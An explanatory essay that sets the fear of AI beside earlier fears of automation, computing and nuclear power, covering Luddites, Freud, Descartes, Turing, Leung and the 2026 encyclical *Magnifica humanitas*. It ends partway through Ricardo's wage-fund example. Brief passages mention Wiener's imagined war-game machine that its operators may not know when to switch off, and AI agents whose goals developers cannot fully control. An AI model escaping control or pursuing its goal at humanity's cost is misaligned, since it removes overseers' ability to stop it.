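# Fear of new technology and fear of AI: how automation, computing and nuclear energy compare

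## What do people fear when they fear a new technology?

Fear of new technology is older than the factory. In 1675, English weavers destroyed machines that did their work, and in the 1810s the Luddites, who were textile workers, disabled knitting frames. In the twentieth century people feared automation, computers, the hydrogen bomb and nuclear power stations, and many now fear artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to build machines that do what takes thought in a human being. Some psychologists call all these fears technophobia, usually meaning that they are irrational. But whether a fear is irrational depends on the machine and the harm, and the term covers fears that may have little in common, such as a weaver's worry about next month's wages and a parent's worry about nuclear war.

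### Four kinds of fear

Most fears of technology concern work, control, physical destruction or human standing. Each can occur without the others, but they often occur together. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, traces all four through a single decade.

Displacement fear is the fear that machines will take people's work or make them economically unnecessary. American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. Critics expected unemployment to rise and thought that workers who kept their jobs would become parts of the machinery. A machine doesn't have to seem intelligent or endanger a city to cause this fear, since even an automatic lathe can put a machinist out of work.

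Loss-of-control fear is the fear that a technology will act, or that people will use it, in ways its makers can no longer stop. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control by feedback in machines and living things), imagined a machine that had learned to play push-button nuclear war as a game. Following its rules, it would probably pursue a nominal victory even if humanity did not survive, and the people in charge "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". This example combines loss of control with mass death, but control can fail with far less at stake. When a breakdown of the electricity supply darkened New York in 1965, nobody thought that the grid threatened their job or their place in nature.

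People who call a technology "out of control" also need to say whose control they mean. Byrne, in *Technology and Human Existence*, distinguishes technologies that no single person can control, those that no single group or institution can control, and those that humanity as a whole cannot control. Most modern technology is beyond any individual's control, but few people worry about this because companies and governments still have control over it. The pessimists' case concerns the third kind, and Byrne points out that logic alone cannot show whether any such technologies exist.

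People also fear physical destruction. The hydrogen bomb is the purest example. A nuclear reactor is a milder one, since people who live near it may fear an accident, but no one thinks it rivals the mind. The most extreme form is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

The fear of losing a special place in the world is harder to define. An ontological threat is a threat to people's idea of what human beings are, rather than to their lives or incomes. It can trouble only those who believe to some degree in human uniqueness, the idea that a capacity such as reason, language or creativity belongs to humans alone and gives them special standing. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it endangered no lives and hardly any livelihoods, but the match made headlines because many people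 had thought of chess as a test of intelligence.

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) contrasts the fear of bodily harm with the fear of being ranked below machines. As Byrne recounts the story, its characters give up their machines even though they know this will bring terrible hardship, as if the population had suddenly doubled with no more food. They expect that if they keep the machines, they will sink until they "rank no higher in comparison with them than the beasts of the field". Their choice suggests that they fear more than bodily harm, though a novel cannot show how many real people would choose the same way.

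People can also respond to a rival machine by redefining what makes humans different from it. Hong argues that as computers and cybernetics blurred the line between human and machine in the 1960s, writers stopped looking for the essence of humanity in intelligence and began to look for it in emotion. Hong draws largely on social critics, scientists and films, so the evidence is stronger for intellectual culture than for what typists or steelworkers thought.

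### Blows to human self-regard

The classic account of the ontological threat began with Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, who was trying to explain why people disliked his theory, not why they feared machines. *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis* (Freud, 1920; first published in German in 1917) attributes this dislike to feeling. In Freud's theory, all of a person's libido, the capacity for love, starts out attached to the self, and some of it always stays there. He called this state narcissism and extended the idea from the individual to the species. He wrote that science had "three times badly wounded" humankind's self-love.

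Copernicus struck the cosmological blow in the sixteenth century by showing that the earth was not at the center, a position people had taken as a sign of its dominance. Darwin struck the biological blow by showing that humans, who had denied reason to the animals and claimed an immortal soul and divine descent for themselves, were animals too. Freud thought the psychological blow was the most painful. It came from the psychoanalytic idea that much of mental life is unconscious, so "the Ego is not master in its own house". Scientific American's *Copernicus, Darwin and Freud* remarks on Freud's narcissism in ranking his own blow to human narcissism above those of Copernicus and Darwin.

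Bruce Mazlish, a historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, added machines to the list in 1967. He used the psychologist Jerome Bruner's version of Freud's idea, in which each shock removes a "discontinuity", a sharp break that people had believed in. Copernicus joined the earth to the rest of the cosmos, Darwin joined humans to the other animals, and Freud joined the conscious mind to what lies beneath it. Mazlish argued, in words that Byrne quotes, that a fourth discontinuity, between humans and machines, is "no longer tenable, in spite of the shock to our egos". He thought it would be therapeutic for people to accept their closeness to machines. Kirkus Reviews called his 1993 book on the subject, *The Fourth Discontinuity*, provocative but "finally, unconvincing".

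Freud and Mazlish describe changes in what educated people believed about the cosmos, animals, the mind and machines. The further claim that these changes hurt is about how people felt at the time, and it needs support from letters, sermons or diaries. Freud cites none. Aristarchus of Samos proposed in the third century BC that the earth moves around the sun, but Freud concedes that the blow fell only once the idea was generally accepted. This makes the missing evidence matter more, because his case depends on how people received the idea.

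Historical evidence counts against the story that Copernicus dethroned humanity by moving the earth from the centre of the universe. *The great Copernican cliché* (Danielson, 2001) shows that in most medieval cosmology the centre was the bottom. The philosopher Maimonides taught that things grow darker and more inert the nearer they are to it, and Dante put Satan there. Even in 1568, a quarter of a century after Copernicus published, Montaigne described humans as living in "the worst and deadest part of the universe". Copernicans thought they were raising the earth's status. Galileo insisted that it was not "the sump where the universe's filth and ephemera collect", and Kepler felt sorry for the inhabitants of Jupiter, who he thought had a worse position. As late as 1640, John Wilkins, an English defender of Copernicus, had to answer opponents who said the earth was too vile to be anywhere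 but the centre. Danielson finds the dethronement story only from about the 1650s, and names Freud among those who later repeated it.

Stoffel (2022), in *A Persistent Myth*, dates the story's present form to between 1835 and 1925 and thinks it fits the people who told it better than those who lived through the change. Stoffel is more careful than Danielson about the years in between, when two pictures of the universe coexisted. People who still thought of the cosmos as having a top and a bottom would have wondered why the lowly earth deserved to be raised, but those who already thought of the centre as the place of honour could mourn its loss, so a few people probably did feel wounded. Stoffel suggests the story has lasted because it flatters its tellers by implying that they belong to a species brave and clever enough to bear such news.

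Both historians rely on the writings of educated people, which reveal little about ordinary churchgoers, and Darwin's readers may still have felt a blow even if the first one was weak. Still, the sequence cannot be used to predict how people will react to the next discovery. Anyone who attributes fear of AI to wounded pride needs evidence of it from people living today.

Stoffel adds that medieval Christians ranked humans only slightly below the angels, despite the earth's low place in the cosmos. Other historians attribute this to Christian doctrine, above all the belief that God made humans in his own image. If they are right, human standing never depended on where the earth was, so moving the earth from the center of the cosmos could leave it intact. A machine that reasons might come closer to challenging whatever that standing does depend on.

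*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) describes the ontological threat as an "ontological shock", in which people rapidly revise their sense of what kinds of things exist. Chatbots behave in many ways like something with a mind but lack much of what usually leads people to think a thing has one, so they don't fit neatly into the categories "person", "mind" and "machine". People in this state may be fascinated, or unsure what they are talking to, without any hurt to their pride. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, two of whom research psychosis, treat clinical reports of delusions involving chatbots as the visible extreme of something milder and more widespread. The reports are real, but the claim that a milder form is widespread is still a hypothesis.

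### Three senses of secularisation

Many people have believed that the soul makes humans unique, so arguments about machines and human status easily become arguments about religion. The word "secularisation" confuses these arguments because writers use it in several senses. According to Bishop (2021) in *Theories of Religion and Secularization*, the sociologist Larry Shiner distinguished six in the literature. Three of the word's senses matter for the history of thinking machines.

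In its plainest sense, secularization is the decline of religious belief, as doctrines, symbols and churches lose influence. ICLRS's *Secularization Is (Also) Individualization*, an essay from a law and religion research centre, calls this sense "intransitive" because society grows more worldly for reasons beyond anyone's intentions.

Disenchantment is a change in how people explain things. The sociologist Max Weber described it to Munich students in a 1917 lecture, published as *Science as a Vocation* (1919). The central passage, which also circulates as *The Disenchantment of Modern Life* (2006), describes a belief that people could find out how things work if they wished, that no mysterious forces are involved, and that one can in principle "master all things by calculation". A passenger may not know how a lift works but still be certain that an engineer could explain it without mentioning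 spirits. The passenger may also be devout, so disenchantment is different from loss of faith. The philosopher King-Ho Leung uses the phrase "secularisation of thought" for the change by which people come to understand thinking without reference to soul, God or life. This change belongs mainly with Weber's idea.

Religious ideas can also take a secular form rather than simply fade, as when hope of salvation becomes hope of progress. ICLRS calls this the "transitive" sense of secularisation, because Christian ideas are the object that modern people secularise. The German philosophers Karl Löwith and Hans Blumenberg long disputed whether the modern belief in progress has such an origin. A critic who calls fear of AI a disguised apocalypse is making this kind of claim, and falling church attendance is not evidence for it.

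### Moral panic and the fear of AI

A moral panic is public alarm about a supposed threat to society's values that is out of proportion to the harm. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) sets out the stages of the classic model, which comes from the sociologist Stanley Cohen. First, the press exaggerates a fairly minor incident. Politicians and other public figures then condemn those involved as a danger to society, experts offer diagnoses and remedies, and the authorities respond with new laws, punishments or surveillance that often outlast the alarm. The target is usually a marginal group, which Cohen called a "folk devil".

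Alarm is easy to document, but it is harder to show that it is disproportionate, because that requires a separate estimate of the harm. Anyone who calls a fear a moral panic has already made such an estimate. Luccioni and LaCroix apply the term to AI. They argue that the heads, chief scientists and investors of the leading AI companies spread the alarm themselves, since a product that could end civilisation must be powerful and therefore valuable. That is a good reason to check what the companies say, but how dangerous the product is depends on evidence about the systems themselves.

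As of late 2026, the strongest of these systems hold long conversations that many people find absorbing, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its system Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI systems increasingly work as agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision, and developers' methods for keeping them to the intended goals are imperfect.

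People now have all four fears about AI. They argue about what it will do to their work, and some of the field's most respected researchers warn that it could escape human control and lead to human extinction. Pollak and colleagues describe how it unsettles older ideas about minds. Other worries fit the four less well. Luccioni and LaCroix report that placards at protests show killer robots, but also surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. They add that, in polls, most US citizens oppose building more of the data centres that AI runs on, and that New York State and Thailand have temporarily halted construction. They also note that "AI" can mean a method, a product, an industry or a machine that does not yet exist, so two people at the same protest may want to stop different things.

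## How did thinking come to be seen as something a machine could do?

Between 1637 and 1950, a few European writers and inventors gradually built the argument that a machine could do work once credited to the soul. They did not belong to a single school, some never read the others, and at least one, Descartes, would have rejected the conclusion.

### Descartes and the two tests

In the Aristotelian philosophy that European universities taught around 1600, a soul was whatever made a living thing alive, so plants and animals had souls too. René Descartes attributed most of the soul's functions to the body. In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), he argued that the heart's motion follows from the arrangement of its parts as necessarily as a clock's motion follows from its weights and wheels. He explained sleep, dreams, hunger and even memory and imagination in the same way. He thought anyone who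 had seen the moving figures that craftsmen built should find it easy to regard the body as a machine made by God.

Descartes thought animals were only machines. He argued that if someone built a device with the organs and outward shape of an ape, nobody could tell it from a real one. But he thought people could tell a machine in human shape from a real person, and he proposed two tests for doing so.

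The first was conversation. A machine might utter words, and might even ask what you wanted when you touched it in one place and cry out in pain when you touched it in another. But it could never arrange words in varied ways to answer whatever someone said to it, as even the dullest person can. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words without showing that they understand them, while people born deaf invent signs of their own, so the obstacle was not the organs of speech.

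The second was versatility. Descartes called reason "an universal instrument" that serves on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He thought no machine could contain enough of these to cope with everything in life. Outperforming people at one task didn't prove that a machine had a mind, since a clock measures time more exactly than any person and has no mind.

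Descartes concluded that the rational soul cannot arise from matter and that God must create it expressly. He cared about this for religious reasons, warning that people who thought animals had the same kind of soul as humans would infer that humans had no more to hope for or fear after death than flies and ants do.

Descartes argued that humans must have souls because they can converse in ways machines cannot, so his argument depends on a prediction about machines. Current chatbots give varied and relevant replies to almost anything people type. A follower of Descartes must therefore either credit them with souls or admit that conversation was never a reliable sign of one.

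### Reasoning as reckoning

Thomas Hobbes, an English philosopher who had argued with Descartes in print, defined reason as "nothing but reckoning" in *Of Reason and Science*, the fifth chapter of his *Leviathan* (1651). By reckoning he meant adding and subtracting, and he held that reason had no role where neither was possible. He applied this definition to more than numbers. In his account, logicians add two names to make a statement and two statements to make a syllogism, political writers add up agreements to find people's duties, and lawyers add laws to facts to find what is right and wrong in private dealings.

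In the same chapter, Hobbes attacked Descartes's conception of the soul. He listed "immaterial substances" with "round quadrangle" as words that mean nothing.

Historians of AI often treat Hobbes as an ancestor because, if reasoning is calculation, a device that calculates does at least some of what reason does. But Hobbes was describing people, and he required them to begin from the definitions of words as well as calculate correctly. He compared someone who takes conclusions on trust from books to the head of a household who adds up the totals of the bills without looking at what each was for. Such a person "does not know anything, but only believeth". An adding machine also adds the totals without regard to what the bills were for, so it is far from clear that Hobbes would have said it reasoned.

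### La Mettrie's thinking matter

Hobbes did not explain how the body could do this reckoning. Julien Offray de La Mettrie, a French physician, tried to show that it does. According to Enlightenment and Revolution's *La Mettrie, Julien Offray de*, outrage at his dismissal of the spiritual side of human beings drove him into exile in the Netherlands, where he published *Man a Machine* in 1747.

In *Man a Machine*, La Mettrie argued from medical evidence. He noted that illness can turn a genius into an imbecile, that opium changes the will, that the soul falls asleep along with the body, and that a soldier can go on feeling an arm he has lost. He also found that the human brain is built much like those of apes and four-footed animals, but is larger and more folded. He concluded that the states of the soul always correspond to those of the body, which he called "a machine which winds its own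 springs". Some of his evidence is worthless, such as his suggestion that the English owe some of their savagery to undercooked meat.

Even La Mettrie's good evidence, such as the effects of fever and opium on the mind, does not prove that the mind is physical. A disordered body could impair a separate soul, just as a cracked violin makes a violinist play badly. Descartes could accept these effects too, since he insisted that soul and body are closely joined and, as La Mettrie himself noted, thought medicine could change people's minds and morals.

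La Mettrie had a better argument, though he gave it only a sentence. He wrote that asking whether matter in itself can think is like asking whether it can tell the time. Brass can tell the time only when it is made into a clock, so the fact that stones and clay do not think is no evidence of what matter might do when suitably organised. He also answered those who felt that a material mind would be a humiliation, arguing that a "soul of clay" that grasped the relations among countless difficult ideas at a glance would be worth more than a stupid soul made of the most precious elements.

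La Mettrie explained thinking without an immaterial soul, but he still treated it as something a living body did. His human machine ate, slept, aged and fell ill, and how well it thought depended on what it ate.

### Babbage's engines

The English mathematician Charles Babbage designed machines to do mental work. His Difference Engine, begun in the 1820s, was meant to calculate and print mathematical tables. The Analytical Engine, which he began designing in the mid-1830s, was meant to calculate any function, controlled by punched cards, but he completed neither machine.

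Green's *Was Babbage's Analytical Engine an Instrument of Psychological Research?* traces part of the idea that a machine could think to a project in revolutionary France to produce mathematical tables. Its director, de Prony, divided the labour among three groups. A few of the country's best mathematicians chose the methods, six or eight junior ones put in the numbers, and sixty or eighty people who could only add and subtract did the sums. Babbage hinted that his Difference Engine could replace the third group. He wrote about this as a matter of economy and did not discuss what the mind is. *Automatic Computation* describes his step as extending an industrial metaphor "from thing to thought".

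Lady Byron went to see a model of Babbage's Difference Engine in 1833 and called it "the thinking machine" in her diary. But Luigi Menabrea, the Italian engineer who wrote up Babbage's lectures on the Analytical Engine, wrote that it was "not a thinking being, but simply an automaton". Ada Lovelace, his translator, leaned toward one view in some of her notes and toward the other elsewhere. Babbage usually wrote that his machines could "replace" mental work. He claimed only "some slight analogy" between his mechanism for carrying digits and memory, but on the same page he wrote of teaching a mechanism to foresee.

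Green suspects that Babbage was being prudent, because an open materialist risked professional ruin in early Victorian England. Babbage may instead have thought the talk of mechanical minds fanciful and welcomed the publicity. People were already asking whether a machine could think a century before electronic computers, but Babbage did not pass the question on to the people who built them. *Notions and Notation* credits him with essentially no influence on later technology and notes that hardly anyone knew his work before 1970.

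### Turing replaces the question

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, was one of the few who did know of it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" but dropped it as "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He argued that if the answer depended on how people normally use the words, an opinion poll could settle it, which would be absurd.

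Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Typing hides voices and bodies, since he saw no reason to penalise a machine for its inability "to shine in beauty competitions". A machine might fail the game and still think in some way of its own, but Turing believed there would be no need to worry about this if a machine succeeded.

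This is close to Descartes's test of conversation, but Turing expected machines to pass it. He based this on the theory of computers. A digital computer works like a human clerk following a book of rules, and if someone changes the book, the same machine does a different job. With enough storage and speed, a single computer can imitate any machine that moves between separate, definite states. Descartes had assumed that every new action would need a new arrangement of parts, but a computer can do something new when only its instructions change.

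That removes Descartes's reason for thinking a versatile machine impossible. It does not prove that any set of instructions would produce good conversation, and Turing presented the claim that one could as a conjecture. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly. He also predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

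### The theological objection

Turing listed nine objections to the idea that machines can think. The first was that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to every man and woman but to no animal or machine, so no animal or machine can think. Descartes had reached nearly the same conclusion, but he also proposed tests to tell machines from people.

Turing rejected the theological objection entirely but tried to answer it in theological terms. He first criticized the line it drew between humans and other animals. He saw a greater difference between living and lifeless things, and would have found the argument more convincing if it had grouped animals with humans. He also thought the line would look arbitrary to people of another religion. As an example, he cited the view that women have no souls, which he wrongly attributed to Muslims; Islam does not teach this.

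Turing's main reply was that the objection implies "a serious restriction of the omnipotence of the Almighty". Even if God cannot make one equal to two, Turing argued, he is surely free to give an elephant a soul, though we might expect him to do so only if a mutation had also given the elephant a brain good enough to serve that soul. Turing applied the same reasoning to machines. He thought people find this harder to accept only because they think God is less likely to consider a machine suitable for a soul, and the rest of his article discusses what machines might be capable of.

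Turing then addressed the charge that building a thinking machine usurps God's power to create souls. He replied that engineers would no more usurp it than parents do by having children, and that both would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". In a footnote he admitted that his view might be heretical, since Thomas Aquinas held that God cannot make a man without a soul. He suggested that this might not be a real limit on God's power, and might follow only from human souls being immortal and therefore indestructible.

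Turing called his own argument "mere speculation" and said that theological arguments did not much impress him. In Galileo's time, people had cited the Book of Joshua, where the sun stands still, and a psalm that says the earth shall never move, to refute Copernicus. Turing suspected that the theological objection was popular because people wished to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation.

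Turing's reply about omnipotence is clever, but it answers a slightly different claim. A believer can grant that God *could* give a computer a soul and still hold that he never has. Turing would then ask how the believer knows. Nobody can observe a soul directly, so the evidence would have to come from what the machine does, which leads back to his test. The believer may answer that scripture or church teaching settles the matter without any test, but then the dispute is about revelation rather than computers. *God, souls, and Turing*, a later defence of the objection, argues that it is much stronger than Turing and most of his readers thought.

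John Locke had made a similar appeal to God's power in 1690, when he argued that people cannot know whether God has given some suitably arranged matter the ability to think. This suggestion led a French priest, whom La Mettrie quotes, to accuse Locke of degrading the soul into clay. Locke and Turing show that belief in God does not by itself rule out a thinking machine, and a person can even believe that thought requires a soul and still expect some machines to have one.

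### Leung's thesis

King-Ho Leung's *The picture of artificial intelligence and the secularization of thought* (2019) treats AI more as a philosophical idea than as a set of products. On the conventional understanding, only something alive can think, but AI, as Leung reads it, makes "thinking without life" possible. He contrasts this lifeless picture with Augustine's conception of God as "Life itself". He argues that the idea of AI leads society to favour calculation over existential or spiritual ways of thinking, and so secularises thinking "as an ethical human practice".

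Augustine, a North African bishop who wrote around the year 400, believed that God is the source of the life that creatures receive, and so that a person who turns away from God is less fully alive. His *Confessions* suggests what thinking as a spiritual practice might look like. He addresses the whole book to God and asks for help when he puzzles over memory or time, so that the inquiry is also a prayer. Because the aim is to become a different sort of person as well as to reach the right answer, it would make little sense to hand such thinking over to someone else, let alone to a machine.

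Leung also builds on the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor. In *A Secular Age* (2007), Taylor asked how Western societies went from finding it almost impossible not to believe in God to treating belief as one option among several. He was dissatisfied with what he called "subtraction stories", in which people simply shed superstition and find a natural, secular humanity underneath. He thought people had to construct new ideas of the self and of a good life. If he is right, people also constructed the modern idea of thinking as information processing, and it needs a defence like any other idea.

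Leung's other main source is secular. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), when most researchers in the field were writing explicit rules for handling symbols. He accused them of making four assumptions: that the brain works in discrete steps like a set of switches, that the mind follows formal rules, that all knowledge can be expressed as such rules, and that the world consists of separate facts that a program could list.

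He answered these by drawing on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, two philosophers who began from everyday activity. People who walk into a kitchen notice the kettle rather than the colour of the ceiling because they have a body that can reach and get burnt, and because they came in wanting something. They do not list the facts about the kitchen and then work out which are relevant. A program that relied on rules would need a rule for picking out the relevant facts, then another for when to apply that rule, and so on without end. Turing had conceded part of this when he agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for those arising from traffic lights.

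Today's leading AI systems learn from vast numbers of examples, and nobody writes out their rules for judging relevance. This weakens Dreyfus's regress argument, which worked best against hand-written programs. His claim that understanding depends on having a body and something at stake is harder to refute, and theologians tend to take it up. Ullrich (2023), for example, draws on Dreyfus in *The Singularity of AI?* to criticise the idea of a "singularity", a point after which AI would rapidly surpass its makers.

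### Does a calculating machine imply a theory of mind?

People have long built and described calculating machines without seeing thought as a lifeless process. A machine can produce the same sum as a clerk and have nothing else in common with the clerk. Blaise Pascal, the devout French mathematician, built an adding machine in the 1640s. He later wrote that its results came closer to thought than anything animals do, but that nothing about it would lead anyone to say it had a will. Menabrea admired the Analytical Engine but denied that it thought, and Babbage kept his opinion on the question to himself.

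Drawing a view of the mind from the machine requires a further premise, such as that anything that performs as well as a thinker is a thinker. Turing came close to asserting this premise, and many AI researchers have held it. Many others have not, and care only whether their programs work. Leung's description therefore fits a philosophy that often accompanies AI better than it fits AI engineering.

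Leung's claim about society is harder to assess, since he offers it as an interpretation and says that AI "fosters" a change in how people value kinds of thinking. Testing it would require knowing whether people who live with AI give less time or respect to prayer, contemplation and moral reflection than they otherwise would. Even the research that links automation to religious decline measures belief instead. The order of events also gives some reason for doubt. Hobbes defined reason as reckoning almost three centuries before there were electronic computers, and de Prony's clerks were adding and subtracting by rote before Babbage designed an engine to replace them. Perhaps societies that already prized calculation built machines to do more of it. AI would then be partly an effect of the preference Leung describes, though it could still strengthen that preference.

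The thesis also depends on thinking having once been more sacred than it is now, and the historical evidence for that is mixed. La Mettrie had some reason to call materialism the older of the two systems of philosophy about the soul, since Epicurus taught in the fourth century BC that the soul is made of atoms and scatters at death. Christian Europe did give the intellect a special dignity, but it never treated all mental work as holy. Merchants did not regard keeping accounts as a religious act. Medieval physicians had assigned memory and imagination to cavities in the brain, so Descartes was less radical than he might seem when he assigned them to the bodily machine.

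"Life" also has more than one meaning here. Medieval theologians believed in angels, which had intellects but no bodies. They counted angels as living, but in a sense that had little to do with eating or growing. So thinking without *biological* life was an orthodox idea long before AI, and the new idea is thinking without life in Augustine's sense, in which all life comes from God. Leung's thesis then becomes narrower and easier to defend. It is that some thinking, such as contemplation, once had a sacred standing, which an account of thought as calculation leaves out.

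### *Magnifica humanitas*

Turing's forecast about language has come half true. AI companies now routinely describe their systems as "thinking" or "reasoning", but they can still expect to be contradicted. Pope Leo XIV did so in May 2026 in his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, which is about protecting the human person in the time of AI. An encyclical is a formal letter and among the most authoritative kinds of papal teaching.

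The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) records that Leo signed the letter on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*. In that 1891 letter, Leo XIII responded to the condition of industrial workers by defending private property against the socialists, and fair wages and workers' associations against unrestrained employers. Ascension Press' *5 Key Paragraphs from Pope Leo XIV’s Magnifica Humanitas* notes that the new encyclical names the anniversary in its third paragraph and presents AI as today's social question, as industrial capitalism was in 1891. At the launch, Leo XIV (2026) also drew a comparison with the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament, and said that every great technical power needs moral discernment and public control.

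The link with *Rerum novarum* places AI in a tradition of teaching about work and power, but Leo also takes a position in the encyclical on whether a machine has a mind. In paragraph 99, as Ascension Press quotes it, he writes that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence". He says they have no experiences and no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not mature, and that their power "remains entirely tied to data processing". Two Vatican departments had already drawn a similar distinction in *Antiqua et nova*, a doctrinal note of January 2025. According to Jesuits Africa, the shared position is that AI can imitate intelligent behaviour without having human intelligence in the full sense.

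The emphasis on the body recalls Dreyfus, but the reasons for it are Christian. Spadaro (2026), in *Magnifica e ferita*, calls the encyclical a document about algorithms that culminates in flesh, because near its end Leo puts the Incarnation, the belief that God became a human being, at the centre. On this reading, the body matters for much more than helping a mind deal with everyday places such as kitchens, because God took on a body.

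Sympathetic readers have found Pope Leo's account of AI in *Magnifica Humanitas* too thin. Just Tech's *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI* notes that Leo lists what AI lacks while dismissing transhumanism and posthumanism, movements that hope to go beyond the human condition. It argues that AI could transform relationships and society even without those qualities, and cites the political writer Yuval Levin, who thinks that defining AI by what it lacks prevents a full reckoning with it. Ilia Delio, a Catholic sister and theologian, makes a different criticism in *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'*. She finds the encyclical's advice to "remain" human too small. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit scientist in her title, taught that humanity is still evolving towards God.

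### The functionalist reply

Functionalists, whose theory Hilary Putnam and other philosophers developed in the 1960s, would dispute the word "merely". They hold that something is a belief, a pain or an inference because of its role: what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. The material does not matter as long as it can play that role, just as La Mettrie's clock could be made of brass or wood. Turing relied on the same principle. Because Babbage's engine was designed to be wholly mechanical, he concluded that electricity, which computers and nerves share, could not be what mattered, and that one should look instead for "mathematical analogies of function".

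Functionalists add that for some activities a good enough imitation is the real thing. A machine that imitates addition and gets the right totals has added, whereas a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. If intelligence is like addition, a system that reliably solves new problems is intelligent, whatever it is made of. Functionalists can also answer the remark about data processing by pointing out that many scientists think the brain works by processing information too. And since people never inspect one another's minds directly, they follow what Turing called "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Functionalists ask why that convention should exclude machines.

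John Searle's 1980 reply uses almost the same picture that Turing had used to explain the computer. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a book of rules to answer written questions in Chinese. The answers are excellent, but the person understands none of them, so Searle concluded that following rules for symbols is not enough for understanding. Functionalists usually answer that the person is only one component, and that any understanding belongs to the whole system. Searle thought this absurd and imagined the person memorising the book. The dispute remains unsettled, partly because people's intuitions about the room differ so sharply.

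A functionalist can deny that today's AI thinks. Two systems can give the same answers by different means, and for functionalists, whether a chatbot only imitates intelligence depends on what happens inside it, which researchers can investigate. A vast table that listed a reply to every possible question would pass Turing's test, but few functionalists would call it intelligent. Leo's list also contains different kinds of things. A machine might reason without feeling joy or pain, so a functionalist could accept everything the encyclical says about feeling while rejecting what it says about intelligence.

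Catholic teaching on human dignity does not depend on winning this argument either. *A.I., the Incarnation and the true source of human dignity* (America Magazine, 2026) bases dignity on God's action, which gives humanity "an origin and a destination that no machine or model shares". Someone who believes this can watch a machine pass both of Descartes's tests without thinking any less of human beings. People who base human dignity on the ability to reason have more cause to worry about what machines will do next.

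## Did machines make workers superfluous, as earlier generations feared?

Most people who feared machines feared losing their livelihoods. This fear is easier to check than other fears about machines because there are records of employment and wages. These records are especially full for the mechanisation of the British textile trades between about 1780 and 1850, and for the period of American alarm about automation in the 1950s and 1960s.

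### What the Luddites wanted

The Luddites broke machines in three parts of England between 1811 and 1816, and their aims differed from place to place. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) argues that later writers have greatly exaggerated how much the fear of being replaced by machines drove them.

The riots began around Nottingham, where people had knitted stockings on frames for generations. The knitters objected to low wages and to the way employers ran the trade, including the use of wide frames to make cheap, inferior goods, but not to the frame itself. In Lancashire, weavers attacked steam-powered looms, but Mokyr and colleagues think the machines were mostly a convenient target in a dispute between industrialists and their workers. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot".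 Strikes were hard to organise when workers were scattered across many small workshops, and a broken machine cost the employer money at once.

Only the Yorkshire Luddites come close to the modern meaning of "Luddite". They were croppers, skilled men who trimmed the raised fibres from woollen cloth, and they were well organised and determined to slow mechanisation. Shearing frames could do their job, and many croppers lost their work.

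The protests ended largely because the state suppressed them. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, the government sent some 12,000 troops, and a mass trial at York in January 1813 led to executions and transportation. So the end of the movement does not show that machinery had stopped hurting people. The Swing riots of 1830–32, in which farm labourers in southern England smashed threshing machines, were one of the few times that political action slowed mechanisation, though the rioters were as angry about cheap Irish labour as about the machines.

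### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, the most influential British economist of his day, at first thought workers had no reason to fear machinery. He told the House of Commons in 1819 that it did not reduce the demand for labour. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) suggests that he had cotton spinning in mind.

In the early eighteenth century it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn. The spinning mule cut this to about 2,000 hours around 1780, and by about 1795 power-assisted mules had cut it to 300. Workers rioted against the spinning machines in 1779, but the protests soon died away because the cheap new yarn created work for weavers. Many former spinners took up weaving, which was easy to learn, needed little equipment and could be done at home.

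Ricardo retracted his opinion two years after his speech. In a chapter on machinery, which he wrote for the 1821 edition of his *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he concluded that workers' belief that machines often harmed them was not based on "prejudice and error".

His reasoning relied on what economists call the wage fund, the stock of food and other necessities that employers have to support workers. In his example, a capitalist has £20,000. Buildings and tools account for £7,000, and the other £13,000 pays workers, who produce goods worth £15,000 in a year. That replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist sets half the workers to building a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce goods worth £7,500. The capitalist is as rich as before, but taking the usual £2,000 profit from the goods leaves only £5,500 for wages.

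| | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, tools and machinery | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Fund for wages | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Total capital | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Goods produced in a year | £15,000 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 |

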